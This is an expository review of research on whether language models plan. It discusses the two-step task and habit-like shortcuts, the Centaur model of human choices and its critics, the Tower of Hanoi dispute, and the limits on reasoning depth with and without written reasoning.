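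Telling a model that gold coins are worthless does not devalue the rewards used in its training. Developers reward models for following instructions and answering questions correctly, and the correct answer here is silver. A model that chooses silver may therefore be giving the kind of response that its training made habitual, unlike a rat that stops pressing for a devalued food, which is departing from the response that its training rewarded.

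## Can a system that does not plan make the same choices?

A model can answer a devaluation question correctly through something like habit, because its training rewarded correct answers. The two-step task has a similar weakness. Psychologists infer planning when a subject that has found treasure chooses the same ship again if the ship went to its usual destination, and switches ships if it went to its rare one. Several strategies that don't involve looking ahead also produce this pattern.

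### A rule with four rows

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several artificial learners on the two-step task to see which could pass for planners. One of them attends only to the planet it has just visited and whether it was rewarded there. It ends up following a fixed rule, which looks like this in the spaceship story:

| Last planet | What the traveller found | Next ship |
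|---|---|---|
| Planet X | Treasure | Ship X |
| Planet X | Nothing | Ship Y |
| Planet Y | Treasure | Ship Y |
| Planet Y | Nothing | Ship X |

Suppose the traveller takes ship X, makes a rare trip to planet Y and finds treasure. Following the third row, the traveller takes ship Y next, as a planner would. If the traveller finds nothing on planet Y, following the fourth row means staying with ship X, which a planner would also do. After a common trip to planet X, following the first two rows means staying with ship X if there was treasure and switching if there was none.

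The rule therefore gives the planner's choice in all four cases of the earlier worked example. But a traveller can follow it without knowing how often each ship reaches each planet, what either planet is worth, or even which ship they took last. They look up what has just happened without considering what will happen next.

The simulated learner acquired this rule through model-free learning. It stored two values for each row, one per ship, and after each trip it moved the relevant value slightly towards the reward it received. Once the values settled, it had nothing more to learn, because the same four rows work wherever the treasure is.

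Rewards can teach the rule more easily in some versions of the task than in others. Akam and colleagues used a simplified version, similar to the one for rats, in which each ship reaches its usual planet 80% of the time. One planet gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these chances swap every 50 trials. If both planets were equally likely to be better beforehand, finding treasure on planet X makes it 80% likely that X is better. The chance of treasure on the next trip is then about 61% with ship X and 39% with ship Y.

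The original task is less predictable. If we take 62.5% and 37.5% as typical chances of treasure on the better and worse planets, the same calculation gives about 51% with ship X and 49% with ship Y. A learner would need a great many trials to notice such a small difference. In the simulations of the original task, the learner showed only a weak version of the planner's pattern.

A language model that had learned the rule from its training text could apply it as consistently on the original task as on the simplified one. The prompt makes this easy because the log of earlier trips ends with the last planet visited and what the traveller found there. With CogBench's ship names, the model only has to pick the ship named after that planet if the traveller found a reward there, and the other ship if not.

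### Looking further back than the last trip

The rule and a planner part ways when earlier trips matter. Suppose planet X has paid well lately and is worth 0.8, while planet Y is worth 0.2. The traveller takes ship X to planet X and, for once, finds nothing. If it moves its estimate halfway towards the latest result, as in the earlier example, planet X drops to 0.4. The ships are then worth:

Ship X = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34

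Ship Y = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.26

A planner stays with ship X after this one disappointment, but a system following the four-row rule switches to ship Y. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking how far back trips affected the choice of ship. The planner's choices depended on many earlier trips, with older trips mattering less, while the rule-follower's choices depended only on the last trip.

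CogBench's model-basedness score and the tests that Binz and Schulz ran on GPT-3 use only the last trip, so they can't distinguish a planner from a subject following the rule. A subject that followed the rule on every trial would get the highest possible score, which is a b₃ of 2 in the linear version of CogBench's regression. A planner that remembered a good run on planet X would sometimes stay after finding nothing there, which would lower its score.

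So although GPT-4 scored far above the human average, its score is no stronger evidence of planning than a moderate score would be. It doesn't show that GPT-4 used the rule either, because a planner that gave nearly all the weight to its latest result would also score close to 2. Adding earlier trips to the regression would be an easy way to investigate whether GPT-4 planned or used the rule.

Simplifying the task creates another problem. Akam and colleagues found that even an ordinary model-free learner, which stores one value per ship, can then look like a planner. When this learner strongly prefers a ship, that ship is usually the right one, so the learner tends to make a common trip and find treasure. It then repeats its choice, largely because its preference was already strong. Treasure on a rare trip more often follows a wrong choice, which the learner mostly makes when its preference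 is weak, so it is more likely to switch on the next trial. The learner therefore repeats its choice less often after treasure on a rare trip than after treasure on a common one, although it ignores whether trips are rare.

Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by including in the regression whether the subject had just taken the better ship. The false signal is tiny in the original task, so they don't think it casts doubt on the results from people. It would matter if an experimenter made the task more predictable so that planning would help a language model more.

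### Guessing which planet is better

A more sophisticated learner in the same simulations assumes that one planet is currently better than the other and estimates which. Suppose it starts the simplified task with equal odds for both planets and finds treasure on planet X. Its estimate that planet X is better rises to 80%. If it finds treasure there again, the estimate rises to about 94%, ignoring the small possibility that the planets have just swapped. It then takes ship X if planet X is more likely to be better, and ship Y if planet Y is.

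This learner uses many past trials, so including earlier trials in the analysis doesn't distinguish it from the planner. It also earned as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a mathematical model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. Even with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each learner, the differences in fit were small, especially on the original task. People typically complete about 200 trials in an experiment.

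Whether this learner plans is debatable. Unlike the rule-follower, it has a belief about the hidden state of its world and uses that belief to choose. But it goes straight from "planet X is better" to "take ship X" without predicting where the ship will fly. Akam and colleagues describe its belief as a form of world model that lets it approximate a planner's behaviour. The definition of planning used here excludes this learner because it doesn't work out where its actions would lead.

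Akam and colleagues think such strategies are unlikely to explain most results from people, who do few trials and usually hear how the task works before they start. They are more worried about animals, which have plenty of time to discover regularities during training. People who practise much longer may also change strategy. In one experiment they cite, a demanding second task stopped interfering with people's apparently model-based choices after extensive practice, which suggests those choices had become automatic.

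A session in Binz and Schulz's experiment had only 20 rounds, too few for a language model to discover a new rule from rewards, but the model could already have learned one in training. However, language models don't tire, so experimenters can run them for thousands of trials. This makes comparing models fitted to their choices more practical than it is with people.

Changing where the ships fly would make the shortcuts harder to use. If ship X starts flying mostly to planet Y, a traveller that takes ship X after finding treasure on planet X will usually end up in the wrong place. A planner can update its flight probabilities and keep planning. Akam and colleagues suggested this change, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a later version in which a cue announces each reversal. A learner could still cope with announced reversals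 by memorising eight rows instead of four. Its choices just after the first reversal would be the most informative, because it would not yet have had time to learn the new rows from rewards.

### Stored predictions of where actions lead

A successor representation is a more capable substitute for planning. For each starting point, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. It calculates the value of a starting point as

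V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′.

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ after starting from s, usually with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. The learner can learn M from experience using prediction errors, much as a model-free learner learns its values, but these errors concern which states it visits rather than how much reward it receives.

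On the two-step task, the stored record for ship X would contain 0.7 visits to planet X and 0.3 to planet Y, the same numbers as the flight probabilities in the planner's formula. After treasure on a rare trip, the learner would therefore value the ships at 0.49 and 0.61, as the planner does. If both learn the planets' values in the same way, they will make the same choices as long as the flight probabilities stay fixed, as they do throughout the original task.

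CogEval's six-room maze can distinguish them. Suppose a learner has walked through the maze. Its record for room 1 includes room 3 and room 5, whose chest holds $10. Its record for room 2 includes room 4 and room 6, whose chest holds $50. In reward revaluation, the learner finds that the chest in room 5 now holds $100. It combines its old record with the new amount and correctly switches to room 1.

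In transition revaluation, the learner starts in rooms 3 and 4 and discovers that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. It updates its records for those two rooms, but it still has room 1 recorded as leading to room 5, so it keeps choosing room 2, which now leads to only $10. It won't choose correctly until it also updates the records for rooms 1 and 2. Success on reward revaluation thus rules out simple model-free control but leaves a successor representation as a possible explanation.

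Akam and colleagues mention successor representations, which record where actions lead, as another way to approximate planning with less computation. A learner with such a record is closer to planning than the rule-follower because it can respond correctly when the treasure moves to any place it has a record of reaching. But it still looks up the outcomes of its actions instead of working them out.

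When a prompt describes every route, as in CogEval's small mazes, the text can serve as the stored record. The model only has to read where each route ends and compare the chests.

### Can model-free training teach a network to plan?

The strategies in the simulations so far were written by hand. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a recurrent neural network that learned its strategy through training. Such a network carries information forward from one step to the next. They trained it on many sessions of the two-step task with a model-free algorithm, which adjusted the network's weights according to prediction errors. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on new sessions, where its choices showed the same pattern as a planner's.

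The network could have learned to plan even though its training was model-free. "Model-free" describes how the weights changed during training, not what the network computes when it chooses a ship. Training rewards whatever earns more treasure, and predicting where each ship will fly is one way to earn it. A child rewarded only for winning at chess might learn to think ahead in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn part of this skill. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a network that Jensen and colleagues trained in 2024. The network learned when to plan, and it planned more in unfamiliar situations. Its simulated sequences of future steps resembled the replay of routes in the rat hippocampus.

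Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show that their network planned. In a task whose structure stays the same, a network can do as well as a planner by estimating which planet is better and taking the matching ship. Training shouldn't favour either method, except perhaps the estimate, because it is simpler to compute. Both methods are equally likely to produce the planner's pattern on the two-step task, but evidence from inside the network might show which one it used.

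Developers likewise train many language models with reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily make the models' choices model-free. Nor are those choices necessarily model-based if they match the pattern a planner would produce.

### Centaur, a model trained to choose like people

A system might also produce the planner's pattern by imitating people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on human choices and named the result Centaur. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, including the two-step task with spaceships. Each prompt describes one person's complete session in words, and the training made Centaur give a higher probability to the choices that person made. Binz and colleagues left Llama's 70 billion parameters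 unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of that number.

A model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's choice, averaged over all choices. Perfect prediction gives an error of 0, and guessing evenly between two options gives ln 2, or 0.693. On people whose data were not in the training set, Centaur's error was 0.44. Llama without the extra training had an error of 0.58, and cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments had 0.56. Centaur predicted people better than these specialised models in all but one experiment.

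Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on a two-step experiment by Feher da Silva and Hare in which people travelled by magic carpet, a story that did not appear in Psych-101. Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a model that mixes model-based and model-free control. These errors mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for the mixed model.

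This test shows that Centaur doesn't depend on the words "spaceship" and "planet". It is weaker evidence about planning, because the carpets behave just like the ships, so the four-row rule works equally well if the traveller replaces "ship" with "carpet". The mixed model was also at some disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues had fitted its settings to people in a spaceship experiment, and different instructions can change how much people plan.

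Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by itself, adding each of its choices to the prompt. Some runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based, and others mixed, much as people's do. The match is impressive, but it makes the task harder to use as a test of whether a system plans. Every run came from the same weights, and the extra training had rewarded Centaur only for predicting what people would do. In its model-based runs, Centaur may work out consequences, or it may reproduce the choices of model-based people with something like the four-row rule.

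### Can ordinary language models match it?

Centaur's low error would be less remarkable if models with no training on human choices predicted people equally well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tested this on the two-step task with five general-purpose models that had not received Centaur's training. A retrieval system gave the models a file describing the reward scheme, and the experimenters compared their answers with 300 human choices. The table shows the results alongside those Binz and colleagues reported. The last column converts each error into the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

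| System | Error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with reward scheme | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o with reward scheme | 0.55 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with reward scheme | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reward scheme | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with reward scheme | 0.58 | 56% |
| Mixed model-based and model-free model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
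| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* concludes that Centaur's fit on this task is neither unique nor evidence that it chooses as people do. It cautions that the models' errors are not strictly comparable. Centaur's errors are calculated directly from the probabilities it computes, while for the other models, the experimenters asked for each choice 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's.

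This counting method is odd because the models were set to give their most likely answer every time. Any variation in their answers came from small irregularities in how the companies' computers run the models, so a model that picks ship X in 90 of 150 attempts doesn't necessarily give ship X a probability of 60%.

A bigger problem is that the file listed, for each trial, the planet that each ship would reach and the aliens that would give treasure. No human participant had this information. It could help a model predict people's choices, because people tend to pick aliens that have been giving treasure, and those aliens are more likely to give it again. When the experimenters removed the current trial's rewards from the file, the error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1. Both errors are close to what guessing would produce, and worse than the 0.63 that Binz and colleagues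 reported for plain Llama 3.1.

The near-match with Centaur therefore seems to depend on knowing the outcomes in advance, so it is poor evidence that ordinary models can predict people equally well. The broader argument does not depend on this result, because two systems can make the same choices for different reasons, however well either fits the data.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also scores Centaur on whether it has the components that people are thought to use on the task. It gives no credit for model-based evaluation, on the grounds that Centaur computes each choice in a single pass through the network and has no explicit representation of the flight probabilities. This reasoning is questionable because a single pass goes through many layers, which could in principle combine flight probabilities with planet values. The evaluation did not examine the network's activity to see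 whether they do.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting someone's next choice can be much easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the chances swap after 50 trials. If a person picks the first option for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45, the rule "they will do the same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a system that used this rule to make its own choices would pick one option and stay with it, even after the chances swapped.

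Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, although the choices came from a simulated learner, not people. When the models made their own choices, Llama adapted to the swap more clearly, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. On a card-sorting task it was not trained on, Centaur made more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

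Namazova and colleagues also tested a gambling task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although its training had included the task. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on the same task (54.12 points against 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. Both results could be right, because the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared overall reward and the general tendency to explore, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better option as its remaining choices ran out.

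They did not test the two-step task, but the distinction matters there too. Akam and colleagues note that people tend to repeat their choice of ship whatever happened on the last trip. A system could lower its prediction error just by detecting this tendency, which does not involve planning. Centaur's own runs on the task are better evidence of whether it behaves like a planner than its prediction error of 0.51.

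### Which parts of the prompt does the prediction depend on?

Several researchers have removed parts of Centaur's prompts to see what it relies on. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat specialised cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the history of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu suspect that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

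Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with a command to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four. It predicted best with the full prompt, so it was using more than the sequence of past choices.

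Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its failure to follow the instruction to answer "J" is weak support for this. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and the people in the log had clearly not answered "J" every time, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction. The result without instructions is also less surprising than it sounds, because the log still recorded what each person saw, chose and won, and a reader could work out much of the task from that.

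Oh and Gobet separated these sources of information in a larger test. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. They then removed information step by step in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. The table shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

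| What the prompt contained | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means the models did worse than guessing, so past choices alone were not enough for them, at least on average across the experiments. The success that Xie and Zhu reported with choice history did hold up on the two sequential tasks they had examined. Oh and Gobet tested their own models instead of the original Centaur, but the training data and method were much the same.

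These results count against the idea that such models merely continue a sequence of button presses, but not against the four-row rule. A system following that rule also needs to know which planet it has just visited and whether it found treasure there, so it would also fail if the prompt said only that it had visited "a planet" and received "some points". Planning on this task requires using the relevant information, but a simple habit can depend on it too.

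Model size is also weak evidence about whether the models plan. Comparing two ships and two planets takes very little computation, so even a network with 0.6 billion parameters might be able to do it. Size made more difference when Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the larger models predicted people's choices clearly better. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend the small models only for estimating how predictable people's choices are in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, and do not present them as an explanation of how people choose.

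### What Binz and colleagues claim for Centaur

Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a point-by-point reply to these criticisms, but their article anticipates some of them. Like Namazova and colleagues, they call letting Centaur play by itself a much stronger test than having it predict the next choice. They also checked whether Centaur predicts non-human behaviour as well as it predicts human behaviour. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's strategies with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and people show a similar difference.

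Their claims have also become more modest. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the article, presented the model as "the first foundation model of human cognition". The published version drops "first" and leaves turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition to future research. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Other critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) object that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can.

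Binz and colleagues' best example of Centaur's usefulness doesn't depend on how Centaur makes its choices. In the experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. One explanation, generated by a language model, was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. It fitted the data worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5, where lower is better.

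Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the explanation did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers revised the explanation to have people weigh both considerations together, and its score improved to 71.7. They used Centaur's predictions to find where their theory was wrong, which they could have done whether or not Centaur reasons about experts as people do.

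## What does failing a task show?

A system can pass a planning test without planning, as the four-row rule does on the two-step task. It can also fail a test of an ability it has. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a subject is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The pupil in Messick's example could multiply fractions but couldn't read the exam, so her low score reflected her performance and not her competence. Failure is good evidence of a missing ability only when the test requires little besides that ability.

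### When the test is the obstacle

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example from research on dogs. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that the dogs lacked object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. Later research found that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

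Language models had a similar problem adding large numbers. A model receives numbers as tokens, not digit by digit, and a common number such as 100 or 99 is a single token. This makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward, because the tokens don't line up with the digits. When researchers reduced this mismatch, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

In both cases, researchers identified an obstacle, removed it and saw the ability appear. Without that last step, anyone could blame any failure on the test. The new test must also not give away the answer. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues.

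Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that the extra demands of a task hide what smaller models can do. Suppose two models are equally good at choosing a ship in the two-step task, but the smaller one more often loses its place in a long log of trips. The larger model will score higher and look like the better planner. This could explain some of the rise in model-basedness with model size on CogBench.

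### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers argued publicly over whether models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi showed a limit in the models or a flaw in the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to models that produce written reasoning, and gradually made each puzzle larger. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and had to list every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

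The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

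*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, but most of the models could use only 64,000. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they had.

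Lawsen also found that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing puzzles that can't be solved. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

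Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the model could run out of tokens. The models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This is convincing evidence against the claim that the models simply ran out of tokens, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a plan or made mistakes while carrying out a good one.

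### Later repetitions

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure on the Tower of Hanoi. In some cases the model's reasoning included a remark that the solution was too long to write out, and in others the model attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Solved, 7 discs | Solved, 8 discs | Solved, 10 discs | Failures with a remark about length |
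|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 61% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 22% | 3% | 5% |

The success rates are approximate. They average about 68% across all sizes, but the study's count of correct solutions implies 64%. The language models that sorted the failures also missed about a fifth of the remarks that human raters found.

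Lawsen's explanation fits most failures of the first two models, both of which Shojaee and colleagues had tested, but few failures of the last three. A remark about length also doesn't prove that the model could have solved the puzzle. Igbinedion and colleagues trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no such remarks. On puzzles with seven discs, the rate of remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one in 30 to two in 30.

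*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving discs legally back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* showed the models the position of the discs after every move. Their performance collapsed earlier than it did without this information, and they got stuck in loops, which suggests that keeping track of the discs wasn't their only problem. A solver following the standard rule never returns to an earlier position, so these models evidently weren't following it reliably. The experiment used two older models and only one run per condition.

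Lawsen's criticism had a larger effect on River Crossing. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues had reported that other models failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

### Does writing out a known procedure test planning?

Success with 100 pairs doesn't require much planning. With a boat for four, one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, so all 197 crossings are safe. A solver that notices this pattern can repeat it without looking ahead. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with no such easy pattern and few valid solutions.

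The standard Tower of Hanoi has the same weakness, because of the rule for moving the smallest disc. Utsho and colleagues found that models could often handle longer solutions on this puzzle than on others. They attribute this to the puzzle's repetitive structure.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle and told them how to pick the disc for each move, so the models didn't have to find a method. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also labelled the discs in random order to prevent the models from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

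They suggest that small errors build up in the network's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, the number of ways in which the output could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula for a task of length c becomes

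accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)).

With r = 0.00005, accuracy falls from 86% at 100 moves to 39% at 200 and 12% at 400. If every move instead had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall from 86% at 100 moves to about 75% at 200 and 56% at 400.

In the results of Igbinedion and colleagues, accuracy also falls faster than a constant error rate per move predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of puzzles with six discs. At the same error rate per move, it should have solved about 85% with eight discs, but it solved 55%. Accumulating errors could explain this, although Raju and Netrapalli found that a different assumption about how errors build up fits about as well. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence that long answers become unreliable than it is for any particular explanation.

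The prompts that supply an algorithm in *The Illusion of Thinking* are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues reasoned that following an algorithm should be easier than finding one, and they repeated the test on another puzzle, Checker Jumping, in case the Tower of Hanoi was too familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail. A model that followed it would still have to search, so it is not surprising that the algorithm didn't help.

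Lawsen's request for a program doesn't test planning either. The standard program is short and probably in the training data, so a model can write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compare such shortcuts to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher wants to know what the student understands. The comparison is fair, but writing out 1,023 moves without an error is also a poor measure of understanding.

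Reliable execution does matter when a model plans in writing. If it loses track of the discs after 100 moves, it can't plan much further ahead than that. This limit depends partly on the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system of language models solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models solved at most 1% of the deepest circuit problems without tools, but about 88% when they could write and run code.

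### Short-sightedness and the model's own output

Language models can also appear to fail when researchers try to use a model's internal activity at one point in a text to predict what it will write later. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that such predictions usually worked only for the next few steps, except on tasks with a regular pattern. This suggests that language models hardly plan ahead.

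Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a different explanation. They propose that a model has a plan for its whole answer from the start, but that the plan changes as the model writes. In their account, the probability of a planned answer s after a text I is

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s).

P(s) reflects the model's general expectations about answers, and P(I | s) reflects how well an answer fits this particular text. Prompts written by people differ from the text that models produce, so at first the model is uncertain what fits and relies more on P(s). As it writes more, it becomes less uncertain and its plan shifts towards one that fits the prompt better. An early plan then predicts later output poorly because another plan has replaced it.

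In Yan and colleagues' first experiment, two small models, Llama and Qwen, guessed the heights of random British adults in 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each with a different starting height. The models' internal activity predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on, and near the end they explained almost 80% of the variation for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen.

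This fits the account, but repetition could also explain it. The models always wrote their most likely next token, which can lead to repeating patterns that are easy to predict. Guessing heights also doesn't involve choosing steps toward a goal, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show planning in the sense used here.

The second experiment tested whether a model's first answers are biased. Each model saw 64 random numbers from a bell curve and added 64 of its own. It then saw only its own numbers and continued the series again. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91 after the original numbers and 9.39 after its own. Across the seven averages that Yan and colleagues tried, however, Llama's first number was significantly closer to the true average after its own numbers in three cases and significantly further away in two. Qwen's showed no significant change in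 any case.

The evidence for the account is therefore mixed, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to ordinary text. If it does, a single question with a one-word answer would test a model when it performs worst, before it has written anything. Researchers could check this by asking the same route question at the beginning and end of a long answer.

### With and without written reasoning

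*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides stronger evidence that one-word answers hide what a model can do. It used star-shaped networks in which several branches of equal length led out from a centre. The model had to name the first stop on the branch that ended at a given target. All branches looked alike from the centre, so the model had to trace the connections along the whole branch.

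Without writing anything first, a tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps, specially trained versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. The standard was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out a search backwards from the target, the models solved problems with 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

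That comparison changes two things, since the training supplied a method as well as room to write. Another result separates ability from performance more clearly. Models trained only on six-step problems never rose above chance, but models trained on five-step problems could solve six-step ones, and the best could solve problems with eight steps. The models trained on six-step problems therefore failed because they didn't discover the method, not because they couldn't carry it out.

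The same difficulty can appear in tasks that don't require choosing actions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that several large models without written reasoning couldn't reliably look up and add more than six numbers in one answer. A model that must answer a seven-step route question in one word may therefore fail because it can't do enough computation before answering, regardless of what it knows about routes.

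Written reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning questions to models with up to 27 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. Their statistical analysis suggested two separate abilities. One is checking whether an action is possible and what it immediately changes. The other is working out what can eventually be reached and what must happen on the way. Increasing model size and using written reasoning both improved the first ability but had little effect on the second.

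In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a right answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance is 27%, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 30%. Working out what can be reached is closer to planning than checking a single action is, so this is a real limitation of the language models tested, though it may not apply to the much larger models that lead the field.

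Huang and colleagues also trained a simple program to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The program was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. The models seem to contain information that doesn't reach their answers, although the program may have learned to combine clues that the models never combine.

### CogEval's negative conclusion

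Momennejad and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models had no planning ability "out of the box". Their best evidence came from the community graphs, where GPT-4 could list the connections but failed to find most routes into a neighbouring cluster, even after reading a description of a search method. Misreading the graph and not knowing a method are therefore less likely explanations for the failure. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 couldn't reliably plan routes through such graphs under those conditions.

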